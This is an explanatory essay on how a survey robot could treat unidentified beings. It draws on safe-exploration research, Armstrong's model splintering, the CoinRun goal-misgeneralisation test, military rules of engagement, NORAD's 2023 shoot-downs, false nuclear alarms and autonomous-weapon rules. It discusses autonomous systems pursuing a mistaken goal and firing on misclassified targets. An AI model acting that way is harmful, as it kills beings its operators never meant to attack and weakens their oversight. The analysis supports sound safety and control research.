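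They first prove that, in general, a program must either keep asking the mentor at a steady rate forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the program could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, the program can learn to avoid disaster while the share of rounds in which it asks shrinks towards zero. The program has to assume that what the mentor knows about one situation carries over to similar ones. This seems reasonable for bears of different sizes, but much less so for the signalling creature, which may look like a bear to the robot's cameras yet differ from one in every way that matters. The result also relies on a mentor who knows the right answer.

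In the same year, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a guard that estimates the danger of each action before the robot takes it. For each of many hypotheses about the world, the guard multiplies the probability that the hypothesis is true by the probability of harm if it is. The guard then picks the hypothesis with the highest product and uses the probability of harm under that hypothesis as its estimate. Bengio and colleagues showed that, with enough independent data, this estimate doesn't fall below the true risk.

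For the object on the route, the calculation might look like this.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Chance that shooting does harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| An abandoned machine | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.0007 |
| A being that matters | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.027 |

The third product is the largest, so the guard estimates the danger at 90% and blocks the shot. An ordinary average would give about 3%. This method handles improbable beings more smoothly than a cut-off at β, because a hypothesis with a small probability can still determine the estimate if it predicts a high enough risk of harm. But somebody has to define harm first. If the definition covers only humans and property, the chance of harm in the third row is close to zero and the guard allows the shot.

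### When "human" comes apart

Each of these methods makes the robot cautious through a setting that its designers choose, such as λ or β, but the setting doesn't show when the robot's concepts have stopped working. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong thinks the robot should be cautious when this happens. He calls it model splintering, which occurs when a concept that was clear in one model of the world becomes ambiguous in a more detailed or more general one.

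The robot's makers might define a human by three features that went together in every training example, namely a human outline, body heat and communication. Give each feature a value of 1 if it is present and 0 if not, and let the robot compute

score = a × outline + b × heat + c × communication, with a + b + c = 1

Every crew member in the training data scores 1, whatever the weights are. At the station, the features no longer always occur together. The table is based on three assumptions: the human in the suit is silent, the machine gives off no body heat, and the creature is warm.

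| | Outline | Heat | Communication | Score by outline alone | Score by communication alone | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew member | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human in the sealed suit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Talking machine | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Signalling creature | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

With equal weights, the creature counts as more human than the human in the suit. This is the earlier problem of a machine that learns from examples, but Armstrong adds a way to detect it. The robot can keep several definitions that all fit its training and check whether they classify what is in front of it differently. Learning to tell tall people from short ones doesn't count as splintering, because all the definitions still classify the same people as human.

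A concept can also splinter without the robot meeting anything new. Suppose the robot watches the creature for a week and then learns that it is a colony of a thousand small animals. Under a rule that counts deaths, killing it could now count as one death or a thousand.

Armstrong's next step is concept extrapolation, which *Concept Extrapolation* describes as taking a concept from a narrow training situation and extending it safely to a more general one. An extreme case is defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields. Armstrong thinks a robot needs only a reasonable extension for the case at hand, not a definition that works in every possible world, and can make another when that one fails. Until it has a reasonable extension, it should act conservatively and ask people for guidance.

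Asking the operators works when they know what they want but haven't told the robot. Armstrong adds that people's own concepts can also splinter, meaning they no longer clearly apply in a new situation. Here the operators haven't decided whether to protect the signalling creature, so the robot will have to hold fire until they do.

A concept splinters if it has more than one "natural" extension, but Armstrong hasn't given a precise measure of naturalness, which leaves a large gap in the theory. Without such a measure, a robot could find a strange definition that conflicts with any sensible one, and every concept would seem to splinter. If the robot kept too few definitions, the creature might count as clutter under all of them. Impact penalties have a similar problem, because the link between a robot's options and the harm it does may hold in ordinary situations but fail in unusual ones.

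The testing so far has been on simple problems. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs through a level to reach a coin, which in training is always at the far right-hand end. Programs trained this way often learn to run to the right, and they run past the coin when researchers move it. In 2023 Armstrong and colleagues at Aligned AI, a company he co-founded, reported that their program could go for the coin in the new levels without any new information about rewards. This shows that a program can detect that reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end are no longer the same goal, and act sensibly. But the researchers could check whether the program had extended the goal correctly because they knew that they wanted the coin, whereas nobody at the station could check the robot's answer about the signalling creature.

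## Orders, rules of engagement and unidentified objects

The station's operators can't check in advance how the robot will classify a being nobody has met, but they can decide who will make that judgment. Armed forces have had to make the same decision for their soldiers and pilots, who also meet things their orders don't mention. Soldiers first try to identify a target. Under their orders, they may fire on their own authority in some cases and must ask a superior in others. The superior can get the orders changed if they prove unsuitable.

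### Who may fire, and at what

Rules of engagement are a commander's orders on when soldiers may use force, against what, and on whose authority. They can be stricter than the law of armed conflict, for example when a government wants to avoid provoking a neighbour.

Such rules usually require positive identification before a soldier attacks anything. The card of rules that American ground troops carried in Iraq in 2003 defined this as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". A soldier who lacked that certainty had to contact the next higher commander for a decision. Air-defence crews use the term for identification based on something they can observe or measure, such as an aircraft's shape or its transponder's reply to a coded signal. In both uses, identifying a target means matching it to a kind that somebody has already described. A soldier who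 met the signalling creature would find no match, so under the Iraq card she would have to ask her commander for a decision.

Soldiers may defend themselves without knowing what is attacking them. The 2005 version of the American standing rules of engagement allows a commander to respond to a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has chosen to defend. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" doesn't have to mean immediate. Neither definition specifies what the attacker is, so a commander could apply both to a bear or to the signalling creature. A hostile act is easier to recognise because the commander can see it happen. To recognise hostile intent, he has to predict what the other side will do, and he has learned to do that mostly from how humans behave before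 they attack.

Orders also differ in how much they leave to the person who carries them out. A detailed order says what to do in each situation. A superior can easily check whether a soldier followed it, but it doesn't help the soldier in a situation it leaves out. A statement of commander's intent gives the purpose of the operation and the result the commander wants. Under American military doctrine, subordinates are expected to act on it "even when the operation does not unfold as planned". The station's operators might write, "Map the valley and keep the crew alive. We would rather lose the robot, the supplies or a month's work than kill a stranger."

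Although this doesn't mention creatures, a sergeant who read it would probably leave the signalling creature alone. The operators can't assume a robot would do the same, because "a stranger" is as open to interpretation as "anyone else". The list of acceptable losses may be more useful to the robot, which can compare a detour or a broken wheel with that list without knowing what the creature is.

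Armies combine statements of intent with detailed rules. A sergeant may choose her own route across a valley, but her superiors keep tighter control over whom she may shoot. The robot's operators could do the same, letting it choose a route that fits their stated intent but giving it a detailed rule for when it may fire.

### Slow objects over North America

Between 10 and 12 February 2023, American fighter jets shot down three unidentified objects over Alaska, the Yukon and Lake Huron. The week before, a fighter jet had shot down a large Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina after it drifted across the continent. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that monitors the continent's airspace, tracked all four. Its commander, General Glen VanHerck, and Melissa Dalton, an assistant secretary of defense, explained the decisions to reporters on the evening of the last shoot-down.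 The Department of Defense published the official transcript as *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023).

VanHerck thought that NORAD was finding more of these objects partly because it had changed its radar settings. A radar that reported everything in the sky would swamp its operators with birds and weather. NORAD therefore used "velocity gates", which discard echoes from anything slower than a chosen speed. A radar can measure how fast an object is approaching or receding from the change in the echo's frequency. If v is that speed and λ is the radar's wavelength, the change is

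f = 2v / λ

At a radar wavelength of 0.2 m, an airliner approaching at 240 m/s shifts the frequency of the echo by 2,400 Hz, and a balloon drifting at 20 m/s shifts it by 200 Hz. An operator who discards all shifts below 450 Hz, or about 100 mph, removes most birds but also the balloon.

The setting made sense for a command looking for bombers and missiles. But mistakes made by this kind of filter are harder to correct than a classifier's, because an object below the gate never appears on the screen, where somebody could question it as they could a mislabelled one. NORAD learned of some earlier high-altitude balloons only by reconstructing their flights afterwards.

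Glesby and Lackenbauer (2025), in *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America*, give a detailed history of the four objects.

| Object | Approximate height | From detection to shoot-down | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese balloon | 60,000 ft | 8 days | Debris of the balloon |
| Alaska | 40,000 ft | 1 day | Nothing |
| Yukon | 40,000 ft | 1 day | Nothing |
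| Lake Huron | 20,000 ft | 23 hours | Wreckage, probably of weather equipment |

NORAD first detected the Lake Huron object on the afternoon of 11 February, about 70 miles north of the US border. It wasn't communicating with air traffic control. VanHerck sent fighters, but they didn't find it before dark, and then the radar operators lost it. Overnight they picked up an intermittent contact that was probably the same object. More fighters reached it the next day, but their pilots were flying so much faster than the object that they couldn't describe it reliably.

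If the object had committed a hostile act, such as dropping a bomb, or shown hostile intent, such as manoeuvring into an offensive position, VanHerck could have fired on his own authority. It did neither, and he judged that it posed no military threat. Because it was still unidentified, the decision went up to the American and Canadian governments. They considered whether the object endangered sensitive sites, aircraft or people on the ground, and whom the falling debris might hit. President Biden authorised the shot. The day before, Prime Minister Trudeau had authorised the shooting down of the object over the Yukon on Canada's behalf.

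Dalton gave three reasons for shooting the objects down. They had passed near sensitive military sites, they were flying at heights where they might endanger airliners, and nobody had identified them, so the government had acted "out of an abundance of caution". A reporter asked why the military had shot down unknown objects faster than a balloon it knew was spying. Dalton replied that the Chinese balloon, unlike the unknown objects, had flown above civilian air traffic. It was also enormous, so its debris could have hurt people on the ground.

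That plausibly explains the timing, but not why being unidentified counted against the objects. NORAD had been sending fighters after unexplained radar contacts for years. It attributed some to birds and others to weather, and sometimes it never found a cause. VanHerck believed that February 2023 was the first time the command had fired at anything in American airspace. After the Chinese balloon, the failure to identify an object, previously a reason to keep looking, became part of the case for shooting it down.

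The radar change should have made each unexplained object less suspicious. Suppose the old settings reveal 10 unexplained slow objects a month, one of which is used for spying, and the new settings reveal 200, five of which are. The chance that any one of them is used for spying falls from 10% to 2.5%, because most of the additional objects are harmless. A commander who has just dealt with a real spy balloon may still be more suspicious of each object than before.

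When a reporter called the three objects balloons, VanHerck replied, "We call them objects for a reason." He couldn't tell whether gas or some kind of engine kept them up. When another reporter asked whether he had ruled out extraterrestrials, he said he hadn't ruled out anything and would leave the question to the intelligence agencies. The White House said the next day that there was no sign of aliens, and nothing in VanHerck's answer suggests that he suspected any.

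His answer does mean that the governments decided to fire before they knew what the objects were. To protect people, pilots checked whether anyone was aboard the Alaskan object and looked for boats and other aircraft over Lake Huron. But the questions VanHerck listed didn't include whether the shot might harm a non-human being inside the object. A survey robot that copied his procedure could confirm that the drifting object carried no people and still kill whatever was in it.

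### What the objects probably were

The leading theory is that the Yukon object was a hobby balloon. According to Glesby and Lackenbauer, a club in Illinois had launched a balloon 32 inches across, made of material like a foil party balloon's, with a small tracker and antenna. After 124 days in the air, on its seventh trip around the world, it sent its last signal from near the south-west corner of Alaska while on course for the Yukon. The balloon cost less than $100, and the missile fired at the object cost about $400,000.

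An internal Canadian military email, since made public, described a cylinder with a metallic top and a package hanging from a 20-foot wire. That is consistent with a balloon, but without debris nobody can confirm that it was the club's. The evidence about the Lake Huron object is better. Canadian documents released in late 2024 show that wreckage turned up on the shore in March 2023. It probably came from a company that sells weather-monitoring equipment, and according to a Canadian air force document, the object may have been a US National Weather Service balloon.

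If the hobby theory is right, a president, a prime minister and their senior officers all reviewed the case without anyone suggesting the right explanation. The club had registered its balloon with the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio, but not with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft. An aviation journalist whom Glesby and Lackenbauer quote doubted that NORAD knew the hobby existed. The review gave officials more time and allowed them to clear the airspace, but nobody involved knew to consider a hobby balloon, a possibility that a radio amateur might have raised if they had phoned one.

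Biden afterwards ordered an up-to-date database of uncrewed objects in the airspace that commanders could consult. In February 2024 NORAD fighters intercepted another small balloon over Utah and found that it couldn't manoeuvre and posed no threat. The FAA judged it no danger to aircraft, and NORAD let it drift on.

### The moon over Greenland

Human review had stopped a much more dangerous mistake in 1960. The US Air Force's new missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, started operating on 1 October, and four days later it set off an alarm at NORAD's headquarters.

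Popular accounts disagree about what happened next. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers waiting on their runways. Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) reports that the system computed a 99.9% certainty of attack, but acknowledges that some sources describe panic and others calm. Two declassified histories are less dramatic. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues write in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* that the radar had picked up echoes from the moon, that the system predicted no points of impact, and that both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, treated the alarm as false. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* adds that the alarm was at level five, then the highest. Neither history's account of the alarm includes the 99.9% figure.

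The moon could look like a missile because of the way a radar measures distance. It times each echo from the most recent pulse it sent. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses. Suppose that it sends one every 0.035 seconds. The echo arrives 0.01 seconds after one of the later pulses, so the radar puts the object at a distance of

300,000 km/s × 0.01 s / 2 = 1,500 km

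Ray reports that in 1957 the Air Force asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. According to Wright, nobody had considered the moon. The moon was therefore an unanticipated category for the warning system, even though it was a familiar object.

The officers on duty didn't need to identify what they were looking at, because they knew that a real attack would produce predicted points of impact, and this alarm produced none. The survey robot's operators could use the same approach to defend the crew. Since they can't list every harmless thing that might approach the station, they can require evidence that a real attack would produce, such as a path that will reach somebody.

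A similar check exposed another false alarm in 1979, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). Test software had somehow put a simulated Soviet attack on NORAD's live displays. By one account, an aide woke the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to tell him that 250 missiles were on their way, and then called again to say 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, the aide called a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected no launches.

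The defense secretary at the time trusted such human safeguards. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less optimistic, and points out that officers might have reacted more aggressively if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. In both 1960 and 1979, the reviewers also had separate evidence to compare with the alarm. The officials who reviewed the Lake Huron object had much less evidence, because the best way to identify it was to examine the debris, which was possible only after it was shot down.

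Engineers responded to the 1960 alarm by keeping the moon's echoes out of the computer. Vehicles near the antennas then caused false alarms, so the engineers fitted the vehicles with kits that suppressed electrical interference. Later, satellites and their fragments set off alarms, and the engineers modified the system to prevent this. The changes for the moon and the satellites made the system ignore objects that people had learned were harmless. Such filters are necessary, but a later threat may resemble something they remove, as the Chinese balloon resembled slow-moving clutter.

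### Two targets near El Paso

By 2026 small balloons were a known category, but people with a new weapon apparently still mistook one for a drone. According to NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026), an unnamed US official said in February that the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection use a high-energy laser against a suspected Mexican cartel drone near El Paso, Texas. The official said the agency had shot down the object, which now appeared to have been a party balloon. The Independent's *How a party balloon sparked a feud between the FAA and Pentagon* relayed similar reports, including one that border officials had fired without telling the FAA. The FAA closed the city's airspace for what was meant to be ten days, then reopened it within hours.

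The administration instead blamed a cartel drone, and the transportation secretary said the military and the FAA had dealt with it. The homeland security secretary later called the operation a joint task force mission. A congresswoman from El Paso said the drone story was not what Congress had heard. Unnamed officials are the source for the claims that the target was a balloon and that the border agency fired at it.

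Later in the month, the military mistakenly used a laser to bring down one of the border agency's drones about 50 miles south-east of El Paso, according to lawmakers cited in *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* (Funk and Toropin, 2026). In June, a New Mexico congressman was still pressing the Pentagon for a report on its coordination with other agencies, according to *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport* (Lopez, 2026).

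The crews had good reason to expect cartel drones. Officials had counted more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, according to The Independent's *What to know about the counter drone technology that triggered the closure*. A crew that sees nearly 150 drones a day will probably come to expect one whenever something small is flying. The mistakes were failures of recognition, because balloons and friendly drones were both familiar categories. The loss of the drone was also a failure to ask the border agency, which presumably knew where its drones were.

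### Asking the other side

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Article 3 requires each side to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning system detects "unidentified objects" or shows signs of interference, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The two governments would mainly use the direct link between Washington and Moscow to do so.

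Article 3 depends on the danger and not on the kind of object, so it covers the moon, a balloon or something nobody has imagined without having to list them. Such broad wording was acceptable because reporting a harmless object does little damage. The government has made an unnecessary phone call and perhaps revealed something about its radar, whereas a ban on lethal force that is too broad can leave a crew member undefended.

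The agreement has gaps. Each side judges for itself whether an object could create a risk of war. Article 3 arguably didn't apply to the false alarm of November 1979, because no warning system had detected any object. The agreement also works only between two sides that already have a channel and understand each other's messages. The station's operators could apply the idea to the talking machine and the drifting object by broadcasting the positions of both and asking whether anyone owns them. This may help if the strangers have radios and know the language, but it won't help with the signalling creature if nobody owns it.

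### Rules for autonomous weapons

Current rules for autonomous weapons deal mainly with human control and only incidentally with unknown beings. The main American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

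The 2023 wording aims to prevent "unintended engagements", which include the use of force against persons or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The signalling creature is therefore covered whether it counts as a person or an object, as long as nobody meant to attack it. An autonomous weapon must also keep to the period and area that its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. This default restricts the weapon when something unexpected affects the time or place of an attack, but it doesn't clearly apply when the target itself is unexpected. A weapon that labels the creature "vehicle" may attack it within the intended period and area.

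The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some operator-supervised defensive weapons if they attack only "materiel", meaning military equipment and supplies. The drafters were separating equipment from people. A weapon whose software recognises only those two groups could classify a living creature as equipment because it doesn't look like a person.

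International negotiators haven't yet agreed on rules for autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has been working on possible elements of an agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The work is to be presented to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can hold up the result. Its drafts describe an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack "a target", which doesn't have to be a person. The protections in the drafts come from the law of armed conflict, which distinguishes between civilians and civilian objects.

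The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed stronger limits in 2021, which show how much the wording matters. It called on states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. That ban alone would not cover a non-human being, however intelligent. But the committee also proposed limiting the remaining weapons to targets such as objects that are military by nature, for example tanks, which works like a restrictive list of targets. The signalling creature isn't a tank, so it would be safe from a weapon that followed this rule and recognised tanks correctly, even though the committee was not thinking of such creatures.

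### When the robot is out of contact

None of this referral works if the radio fails. The survey robot then needs a standing order, which it follows until it hears from someone again. The operators can work out what the order has to cover by comparing two times. The robot can wait for an answer if

time before serious harm > time to restore contact + time to decide

Suppose the robot can restore contact with the station in 20 minutes by driving to higher ground, and the operators then need ten minutes to decide. If a drifting object will arrive in 33 minutes, there is just enough time. If the robot needs an hour to restore contact, it must act on its standing order. That order should be to warn the crew by whatever means it has left and keep watching the object.

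| Decision | Can it wait? | Standing order until someone answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the human in the suit one of the crew? | Yes | Challenge them, and spare them either way |
| Is the signalling creature protected? | Yes | Treat it as protected, record it and keep away |
| May the robot damage the talking machine? | Yes | Go around it or turn back |
| May the robot kill insects to clear its sensors? | Usually | Try air first, and stop if it can't see |
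| What is the drifting object? | Only until it gets close | Warn the crew and don't fire |
| May the robot shoot an animal that is about to kill a crew member? | No | Apply the exception for attackers |
| Should the list of targets include a new kind? | Yes | Leave the list alone |

Only the charging animal requires a standing permission to use lethal force. The operators must settle the wording of that permission in advance, including how sure the robot must be that the attack is real. The other decisions can wait because the robot can do something safer in the meantime. The robot learns nothing about the creature from being out of contact, so losing contact shouldn't give it more freedom to shoot.

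Nuclear forces have treated silence in opposite ways. Wainstein and colleagues explain that American bombers could take off on an uncertain warning without being committed to an attack. Under "positive control", the crews turned back unless they received an order to continue. In the Soviet Perimeter system, loss of contact with the leadership was one of the conditions for launching a retaliatory strike, along with signs such as nuclear explosions, according to the National Security Archive. A few officers in a bunker could then send the launch orders. The Soviet designers feared that an American attack would kill everyone with the authority to respond. The survey station has no comparable reason to treat silence as grounds for shooting, and a broken antenna is a far more likely cause of silence than a massacre.

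Directive 3000.09 sets a cautious rule for uncrewed vehicles carrying weapons that attack only targets an operator has chosen. If communications fail, the weapon must not choose new targets, though it may still be able to attack the earlier ones. That could cause trouble at the station if, for example, an operator permits the robot to shoot an obstruction on the supply route, then sees the obstruction signalling but can't cancel the permission because the radio has failed. Permissions to use lethal force should therefore expire after a few minutes unless somebody renews them. The only exception is the permission covering attackers, which has to remain in force through a long loss of contact. Prohibitions should last until somebody lifts them.

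Raiders might jam the radio. If the robot became more willing to fire when it lost contact, they could use jamming to make it shoot a stranger and start a conflict, whereas if it became more cautious, they could delay its deliveries. The operators would probably prefer the delay, but they need to limit it. The robot can safely wait an hour for an answer about a creature on the supply route, but after a week the crew may be running out of food. When that limit is reached, the standing order should send the robot back to the station with its recordings, which it can do without knowing what the creature is.
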